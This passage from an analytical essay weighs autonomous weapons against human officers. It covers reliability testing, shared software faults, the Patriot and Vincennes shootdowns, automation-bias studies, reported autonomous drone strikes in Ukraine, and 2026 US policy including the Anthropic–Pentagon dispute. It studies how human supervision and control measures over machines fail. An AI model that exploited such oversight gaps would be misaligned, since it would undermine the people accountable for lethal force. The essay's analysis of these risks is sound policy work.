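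Scharre thinks testing can reduce these risks but never remove them. As a system becomes more complex, its parts can interact with each other and their surroundings in too many ways to check. He borrows the idea of a "normal accident", a failure that is bound to happen eventually in any system that is complex and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. But anything with a failure rate above zero will eventually fail, including human officers, so inevitable failure is a weak reason to prefer people. Scharre's stronger point is about how much damage a failure does before somebody stops it.

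### Why a lieutenant needs fewer trials

The captain has probably watched her lieutenant handle tasks like the one at the bridge about twenty times. Even if he did well every time, his true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. No army would field an autonomous gun on that record, yet she puts him in charge of the bridge, and few people would call her reckless.

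Part of the explanation is that the commander has other evidence about the lieutenant. She has known human beings all her life, so she doesn't need to test whether he can recognise a bus or whether he knows that the people inside can die. Someone who can tell a truck from a tractor in daylight can almost certainly do it in rain, and will say so if he can't, so one success is evidence about many situations she never tested. The army has also trained thousands of lieutenants before him and knows roughly what the training produces.

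People's failures are also easier to anticipate than a machine's. The captain knows that a lieutenant who hasn't slept for two days will make worse decisions, that one whose friend has just died may want revenge, and that a new one may freeze. She can often notice these conditions in time to send somebody else. She has no comparable experience to help her predict that the gun will mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle because of the angle of the sun.

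This reasoning has limits. It worked badly with the Australian patrols that Brereton investigated, because they hid what they did from the officers who thought they knew them. It is weak for conditions neither party has experienced, since a year of exercises can't show how a man will behave after twenty hours of real fighting. It can also make a commander overconfident about somebody who resembles her. And nobody has measured how often a lieutenant makes the wrong decision about a stalled bus, which could be 5 per cent of the time. Armies tolerate this uncertainty partly because each lieutenant makes few such decisions and his mistakes affect only his own bridge.

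The captain would make a different mistake if she judged the gun the way she judges the lieutenant. A person who passes a hard test can nearly always do related easier tasks, but software may recognise a camouflaged tank at two kilometres and fail to recognise a school bus at fifty metres. The gun therefore needs more trials than the lieutenant, on a wider range of scenes. Testers can also run far more trials on the gun, including 30,000 with stalled buses, which would be impossible with a lieutenant.

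This gap could narrow if an army used several generations of similar guns for thirty years and kept good records. The army would learn what such guns tend to get wrong, and a new model would arrive with something like the reputation that a commission gives a new officer. Software that changes every few months would never build up such a record. The gap depends on experience more than on trust, so it supports L3 better than it supports D4.

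### A hundred crews and a hundred copies

Suppose a hundred human crews each guard a bridge on the same night, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of firing on a bus. Now replace the crews with a hundred copies of the gun, all with the same hidden fault. There is a 1 per cent chance that something that night triggers the fault, and if it does, every gun fires on a bus. The average number of mistakes is one in both cases, but the guns have a 1 per cent chance of making a hundred mistakes in one night, while for the crews that chance is negligible.

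| | 100 independent crews | 100 copies with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no mistakes | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of a hundred | Practically zero | 1% |

Mistakes can do more harm when they happen together than when they are spread out, so an army has reason to care which pattern it faces. A battalion can recover from a mistake at one bridge but may not survive losing control of a hundred at once. If two sides are close to war, burning one bus by mistake may lead to an apology, while burning a hundred could look like a decision to attack.

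The shared fault is also harder to discover. At least one of the crews makes a mistake on about two nights in three, so the army soon learns that it has a problem. The guns all work correctly on 99 nights in 100, and after fifty nights there is still a 60 per cent chance that no fault has appeared. A general might then reasonably, but wrongly, treat 5,000 gun-nights without a fault as overwhelming evidence that the guns are reliable. Testers would make the same error if they ran a hundred guns side by side for three nights and counted 300 trials, because the test would include only three trials for this fault.

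Scharre worries about this kind of failure most. He defines a weapon's risk by how likely it is to fail and by its damage potential, the harm it could do before somebody corrects it. Damage potential grows with the hazard of the task and the time it takes to correct the failure. If the gun starts firing on civilian traffic once every ten seconds and an operator takes thirty seconds to understand the problem and stop it, the gun makes about three wrong attacks. If nobody is watching, it may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. If every gun of that type has the same fault, the army has the problem everywhere at once. Scharre calls the worst version "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side because of hacking, enemy manipulation, a software error or some unexpected feature of the surroundings.

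He compares autonomous weapons with weapons that need a person's approval for each attack, not with soldiers, and he assumes that both kinds of weapon work properly most of the time. Few autonomous weapons existed when he wrote, so he reasoned from accidents in other complex systems. His argument still seems right for anything that many copies of a weapon share, such as a program, a map or a satellite signal.

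Real crews and real guns are less different than they appear in the table. Crews share training, rumours and orders, and Ramos's snipers and machine gunners made the same mistake in the same smoke. Guns at different bridges don't all meet a bus at the same moment, so a fault in how they handle buses would appear at one bridge first. A bad update that reached every gun at midnight would be much closer to the example. Armies can reduce the danger by updating a few guns at a time or by buying programs from separate teams. Using separate teams helps less than one might hope, because different people make similar mistakes on hard problems. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

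### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

A person watching the weapon might catch faults that tests miss. In air defence, this kind of supervision has failed in opposite ways.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for that classification were too broad, that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery had no working link to its headquarters because its communications equipment had not arrived. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified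 the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. The system had therefore observed friendly aircraft perhaps millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. A fault that occurs once in 500,000 observations will turn up about twice in a million, but, as the rule of three implies, no realistic set of trials would have found it first.

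Navy investigators found that the Aegis combat system on the *Vincennes* had correctly recorded the Iranian airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code before the ship shot it down in 1988. But members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and less than eight minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. The investigators thought that stress and an expectation of attack had led the crew to misread accurate data. The ship's displays also made the mistake easier to make, since they did not show directly whether an aircraft was rising or falling.

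Crews should have believed the computer on the *Vincennes* and doubted it in the Patriot batteries, but a general rule to do either doesn't help a supervisor who can't tell which case she is in. She can improve on the machine's judgment only if she has evidence it hasn't already used and enough time to consider that evidence, and the Patriot crews mostly lacked both.

Crews still make the kinds of mistakes seen in these older cases. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how a crewed American cruiser in the Red Sea fired two missiles at two friendly jets within about a minute. It hit one, missed the other, and had also marked a third as a possible threat. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group was among the first to notice the mistake, having seen friendly markings on a track that others were treating as a cruise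 missile. This supports the demand for a check by somebody who isn't looking at the same picture. The incident also counts against the idea that human mistakes come one at a time, because everyone on a ship can share the same wrong belief.

### How well people check machines

Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the rest worked without one. When the aid did not report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed the aid about 65 per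 cent of the time, although the researchers had told them that the instruments were reliable.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to the use of a weapon in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a quick series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then received a robot's recommendation, which was random. When it differed from their decision, they reversed the decision in more than half the cases in one experiment and about two-thirds in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Soldiers might do better, since the images were deliberately hard and nobody's life was at stake, but they would also be more tired.

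Training does not seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, to diagnose six cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Doctors given sound advice scored about 85 per cent, and those given flawed advice scored about 73 per cent. The doctors knew the subject well and could reject the chatbot's suggestions. The trial was small and concerned medicine, but the participants were experts who had learned something about how such systems go wrong, roughly like the operators an army would hope to have.

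In the bridge example, suppose the gun makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its decisions. An operator who caught 97 per cent of these mistakes would reduce the rate to 0.03 per cent. If she caught only 59 per cent, the rate would be 0.41 per cent, nearly fourteen times as high. The students' figures won't apply exactly to soldiers, but automation bias probably makes soldiers miss more mistakes too. In the earlier model of when a check is worth making, automation bias lowers the share of failures that the check prevents.

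Making the gun more accurate can also make its operator less vigilant. If it makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, and decides once a minute, an operator on an eight-hour watch sees a mistake about every second shift. By then she has accepted several hundred correct decisions in a row. Tate similarly argues that a car can't be trustworthy, however good its software is, if it sometimes needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. An army can insert false alarms to keep operators alert, as airport security services insert pictures of guns into their X-ray images. It can also ask the operator to identify the target herself before showing her the machine's identification. Both measures take time, and armies often use the machine to save time.

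A recent American case involves intelligence instead of a weapon. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report, circulated during the war with Iran that spring, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Hindustan Times summary of the story, *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations headquarters had given a chatbot information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and officials treated it like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and learned how the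 analyst had produced it.

This account is plausible but not officially confirmed. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that it rests on four anonymous sources and that U.S. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear how much of the failure was automation bias, since a hurried analyst can get a manifest wrong without using AI. However, Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that several of CNN's sources said young analysts tend to trust these tools without questioning them enough.

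If the account is right, humans were in the loop at every stage between the chatbot and the boarding party, but each had reason to think that someone earlier had done the checking. The report looked like the work of a trained analyst, so readers gave it the confidence that such work usually deserves. The check that succeeded was to ask where the conclusion had come from. A commander who approves targets on a screen needs to be able to ask the same question and get an answer before the missile is launched.

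### When the link is cut

Remote supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy has good reason to jam. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what a weapon does when it loses contact. It can stop attacking, as Miller's commander would program it to. It can also continue towards a target that an operator has already selected, or keep looking for targets of its own. Stopping is the safest choice for civilians, but it lets the enemy disable the weapon with a jammer. Heavier jamming therefore increases the pressure to let the weapon continue.

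In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports CSIS findings based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Software that guides a small drone over the last stretch to its target raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. In most of these systems, a person has already chosen the target. Hit rates also measure only how often a drone reaches what it aims at, so they include hits on the wrong target.

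CSIS found no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield that located, selected and attacked targets entirely on their own. Other reports from 2026 suggest that this is changing. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes a weapons expert who says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets they find there. If no operator confirms those targets, the Hornet fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone may develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He would have an operator guide it to the target area before it begins to search.

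In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian company that had supplied the technology. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary, says the test took place two years earlier near Bakhmut. Ten small drones flew three to five kilometres to a stretch of the front and then attacked whatever their software recognised. Nobody could see their video or call them back. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

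The evidence for this is thin. There is no footage of the attacks. People inferred from the scene afterwards that the drones had caused the deaths, though many other things were killing soldiers on that front. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* adds that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test. He also sells drones and would like looser rules on autonomy. His account may well be true, but even then it would be a poor test report. He said that everything the drones found in the area would die. The drones could not have failed such a test by killing the wrong person, because the planners had not defined who that would be, and inspecting the bodies couldn't show whether one of the men had been trying to surrender.

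In the second report, a Russian drone killed three civilians, a student and two men, near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its final target without an operator, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) describes the evidence. Ukrainian investigators said it was one of about six drones, none of which was sending radio signals. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, and experts who read its code said it showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. They believe an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and the software then chose a target there, probably the propane tanks.

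The strike and the deaths are well documented, and the evidence for autonomy is stronger than for the test near Bakhmut because reporters saw hardware and specialists examined code. That evidence still comes almost entirely from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side in the war. The reporters saw wreckage from two other drones, and the newspaper did not show the remains of the one that killed the three people. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna proves little alone, since a drone can fly a fixed route without choosing anything. The code is stronger evidence. An analyst at CSIS told the newspaper that, if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack with such a system.

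The machine's choice may not have caused these deaths. Rzeczpospolita reports that the drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building, which suggests that it failed to reach its target rather than failed to recognise it. The investigators also say that a person had picked the petrol station. Better recognition software would have made the attack more accurate, but not more lawful.

If the enemy can cut the link to the gun, the captain has to judge the gun and its test results as if nobody were supervising it, unless it stops when it loses contact. Suppose the gun completed 300 trials without hitting a bus, but only because the operator stopped it twice. With the link working, the gun has no failures on record, though the testers cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. With the link cut, the two stopped trials count as failures, and the testers cannot rule out a rate of about 2 per cent.

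## What governments and armed forces now require

American policy normally requires three senior Pentagon officials to approve a type of gun that selects its own targets before full development begins, and again before soldiers use it. The policy mostly follows L1, because it relies on limits and checks, but it requires far more checking of a machine than of a person. A lieutenant, for example, can take charge of a bridge without anyone in Washington knowing. In 2026 the Trump administration set out to rewrite the policy.

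### What Directive 3000.09 asks of each person

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't require anyone to approve each shot, so the captain might exercise enough judgment by studying the traffic, choosing the gun's hours and deciding whether to switch it on. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the standard was vague on purpose, because the right amount of judgment depends on where a weapon operates.

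| Who | Main duties under the directive |
|---|---|
| Designers, and the services they work for | Build in limits of time and area, protect the weapon against tampering and hacking, and make clear to operators what it will do and how to switch it off |
| Testers | Try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes |
| Approvers | Before development, check the design and the test plans. Before fielding, check the results, the training, the legal review and the arrangements for monitoring |
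| Commanders | Use the weapon only as its designers, testers and approvers intended, with care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| Operators | Train until their service certifies them, then use the weapon with the same care |

The gun must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator. Engineers can verify these limits, which are similar to those a captain gives a platoon, but the limits wouldn't protect a bus inside the permitted area. The directive relies mainly on the people who approve the weapon to protect the bus. They must confirm that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to anyone who isn't a target, but they can do this only for risks somebody has thought of.

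The directive also doesn't specify how many clean trials are enough. It calls for a standard that matches the harm a mistaken attack could do, and for research officials to establish minimum reliability thresholds. It defines minimising failures as reducing mistaken attacks to an "acceptable" level while still completing the mission. One set of approvers could accept 300 clean trials of the gun and another could insist on 30,000, and both would be following the policy.

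This arrangement is close to what Corn wanted, because much of the checking happens before a commander sees the weapon. The directive names the offices responsible, but it doesn't make the people in them liable for a war crime if they approve a bad gun. It sensibly requires a new senior review after any substantial change to the software, the targets or the surroundings, and after smaller changes it requires tests that the safety features still work. The weapon must also be quick to reprogram so that engineers can correct mistakes, although this would also let a bad update reach every gun quickly.

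### Gaps in the directive

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. The directive doesn't apply to mines, so it wouldn't have covered Captor. It also doesn't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon, such as the chatbot that reportedly helped to send a boarding party towards a Chinese ship. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, summarises a legislative provision that would require Congress to be told of any waiver within 30 days.

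The line between the categories is also unclear. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The swarm was semi-autonomous when it left because an operator had selected the formation. If it now searches the area for individual tanks, it may be choosing targets that no person has chosen. A lieutenant in the same position would ask whether the attack still served its purpose.

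Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The best recent evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. In October 2026 it reported on how the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO questioned officials on ten projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

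Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Department's plan for responsible AI, and 29 of that plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. According to L2, commanders can verify a machine's limits, but these findings suggest that verification may fail for lack of staff even where it is technically possible.

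### The changes of 2026

In January 2026 a Pentagon memorandum said the Department would become an "AI-first" fighting force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That seems too strong, because in summer 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still described the requirement as part of the directive. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, has better support for its claim that a rush to adopt AI would conflict with the requirement.

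In April the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The doctrine is unclassified but hasn't been released. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report, carried by NDTV, quotes a chapter on the future that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". At present, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

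A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The reply doesn't contradict the doctrine, since it describes current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so the Department could change this practice without breaking its own rule. Commanders would then depend more on supervision, which failed in the Patriot batteries and which automation bias tends to weaken.

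On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticizes earlier administrations for slowing AI down with "undue bureaucracy", though it also calls for rigorous testing. It orders the armed forces to give machines more to do, but its wording fits D1 surprisingly well because it speaks of trusting people and controlling machines. It calls the armed forces one of the country's most trusted institutions and says this trust rests on an unbroken chain of command and accountability, which it defines as a chain of individuals. AI, by contrast, must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

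A week later Senator Ruben Gallego sent the defense secretary six questions (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies had heard about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing local people so that the host country would expel the Americans, a danger that ordinary testing does little to measure.

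The update was due by 3 September. No revised directive can be found from the three months that followed, nor any report that the Department had issued one. The Department may have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

Congress may settle part of the question itself. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the human-judgment standard and the review process into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. The draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. It would create a register of failures and near misses, which could begin to build the long track record that such weapons lack. The committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to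 test these weapons against enemies that adapt, though the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Despite these controls, the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that a four-star officer would lead it.

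As of early December, the Autonomous Warfare Command was still a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for having the headquarters working. A new combatant command requires a law from Congress, but according to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support in Congress is doubtful.

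One headquarters could help with the problem of twenty people each taking a small risk, because one commander would be responsible for how the weapons reach the troops. But the mission Vincent quotes is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces. An officer whose success depends on speed is badly placed to judge whether a weapon needs another year of tests, so the senior reviews would matter more if the command goes ahead.

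### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disputed who should set a machine's limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, refused.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive gives its reasons (Amodei, 2026). He says that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on for "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". The first claim is about L2, and the second is closer to the argument for a difference in kind. But Amodei also says that fully autonomous weapons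 may one day be critical to national defence, and that he offered to work with the Department to make the models more reliable. He therefore seems to regard the difference as one of degree.

According to Amodei, the Department would deal only with companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. In the White House memorandum of June, the administration gives its reasons for a similar policy. It says that to protect American troops, no company may be able to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system the troops depend on. It also wants a supply chain that nobody can cut in wartime, and it presents the policy as a way to safeguard the constitutional chain of command.

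The administration has a good point about authority. A captain shouldn't discover mid-battle that a supplier disapproves of how she is using a weapon. Officers and ministers, unlike a company's directors, answer to courts and voters for the use of force. Anthropic accepts part of this. Amodei writes that the Department makes military decisions, and that the company has never objected to a particular operation. A limit written into a contract beforehand is also less dangerous than a supplier's ability to turn the system off later, because the army can plan around the limit or buy from another supplier.

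But a model can perform badly at a use that is lawful in principle. Its makers may know more than the customer about how it fails, and a customer who insists on "any lawful use" still has to learn about those failures. The Department could answer that its own reviews are meant to find them, though the GAO's findings make that answer less reassuring. Anthropic's claim about reliability is also hard to check, because the statement contains no failure rates.

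Hegseth announced on 27 February that the Department would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic called this legally unsound in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), promised to go to court, and sued in March. Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted any lawful use. The June memorandum then required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

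Neither side pointed to an operation that the exclusion had prevented. Anthropic said in its reply to Hegseth that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions hadn't affected any government mission, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the Department's AI doesn't select targets. The dispute was about authority over future uses. A ruling on the "supply chain risk" label wouldn't settle how reliable a model has to be before a commander may delegate force to it.

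### Britain and the UN talks

Britain's written standard resembles the American one. The defence ministry's rulebook of November 2024, as quoted by the Australian Army website The Cove, requires "appropriate human oversight". A wider policy, also quoted there, calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All of these standards make the amount of control depend on the situation, as commanders do with their subordinates.

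Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, says that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". If that is true, Britain may be at a disadvantage when radio links fail or attacks come too fast for a human to respond. But an adversary's willingness to remove humans doesn't show that machines would choose targets well, and Britain's mistakes would be no less harmful because an enemy accepts more of them. The wording of the written standard might already permit some weapons to choose targets, so practice could change without a new public rule.

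The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. According to Just Security, the talks were first mandated in 2013, and a group of government experts was still discussing a draft text in 2025. The UN wanted a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026. When the experts met again in Geneva in March, Human Rights Watch urged them to strengthen the draft, which would ban some of these weapons and regulate others. States had still not agreed on a binding treaty that summer, partly because they disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

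The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", as quoted by Bloomberg. This is an argument that delegating to machines differs in kind from delegating to people, and better test results wouldn't answer it. A treaty that banned only the weapons nobody can control and set limits on the rest would be nearer to L1. States could agree to such a treaty without agreeing on whether a machine could ever deserve trust, but they would still have to decide how much human control is enough.

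### A five-second minimum

In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it and they told Congress, and defensive systems that can't wait would be exempt. The group wants human approval to be the normal case, so that anyone who removes the human has to justify it. Lawmakers would need to specify that the weapon holds fire if the operator does nothing, or five seconds of inattention could count as consent.

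The five-second figure comes from research on awareness in urgent situations, including a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars take in a traffic scene. With less than about three seconds, people can hardly understand the scene, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. But drivers know roads well and other cars aren't disguised, so military operators may need longer. The paper's account of the Patriot accidents also suggests that five seconds is too few, since it says that manual control means little when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less.

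More time wouldn't have prevented the best-known mistakes. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute before they fired on the Tornado, although Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time at under ten seconds. The crew of the *Vincennes* had several minutes. In the second Patriot accident, by the group's account, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status as a preparation, but didn't know or had forgotten that the system would then fire automatically. He needed to understand better what the system would do, and the directive already tells designers to make that clear. The exemption might well cover Patriot, whose accidents the paper uses as evidence, because it is a defensive system.

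The group admits that time alone isn't enough. A five-second minimum would at least stop an army from calling a one-second glance human control, but an operator who spends those seconds waiting to press "approve" adds little. She also needs evidence beyond what the machine used, and a commander who won't blame her for saying no.

A fixed minimum also takes the most time where it prevents the fewest mistakes. In the earlier Taiwan Strait example, the system picks out about 89 vessels in every 100, and on average only 0.1 of those is harmless. One operator spending five seconds on each would need nearly seven and a half minutes, perhaps while missiles were on their way. In Tehran the same system picks out about two vehicles in every 100, and one of them is civilian. The operator would spend ten seconds on the two together, although she would probably have several minutes and would need them.

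### Limits that vary with the setting

That arithmetic is a reason to set limits that change with the setting, as weapons control statuses do. The directive, the British standard and NATO's principles all allow for this, but the word "appropriate" is too vague to restrain a commander in a hurry. Someone has to specify beforehand how much freedom the machine has in each setting and what evidence justifies it.

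Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes requiring suppliers to provide a standard document before the Pentagon signs a contract, listing the system's training data, its known failures, the conditions in which it has passed tests, and the uses it isn't fit for. The group cites Maven, an American system that finds objects in images. Its developers had trained it largely on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until the developers added pictures from Ukraine. With such a document, the captain would know whether anyone had tested the gun on a road with buses.

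The captain would still have to notice when the setting changed, which is hard from two kilometres away. A better order would name the conditions that make it acceptable for the gun to choose its own targets. For example, it may do so only while roadblocks keep civilian traffic off the approach road, and it must wait for approval as soon as a roadblock fails to report. Testers can check that the gun obeys this order, but the captain would also rely on the soldiers at the roadblock to tell her if they let a bus through by mistake.
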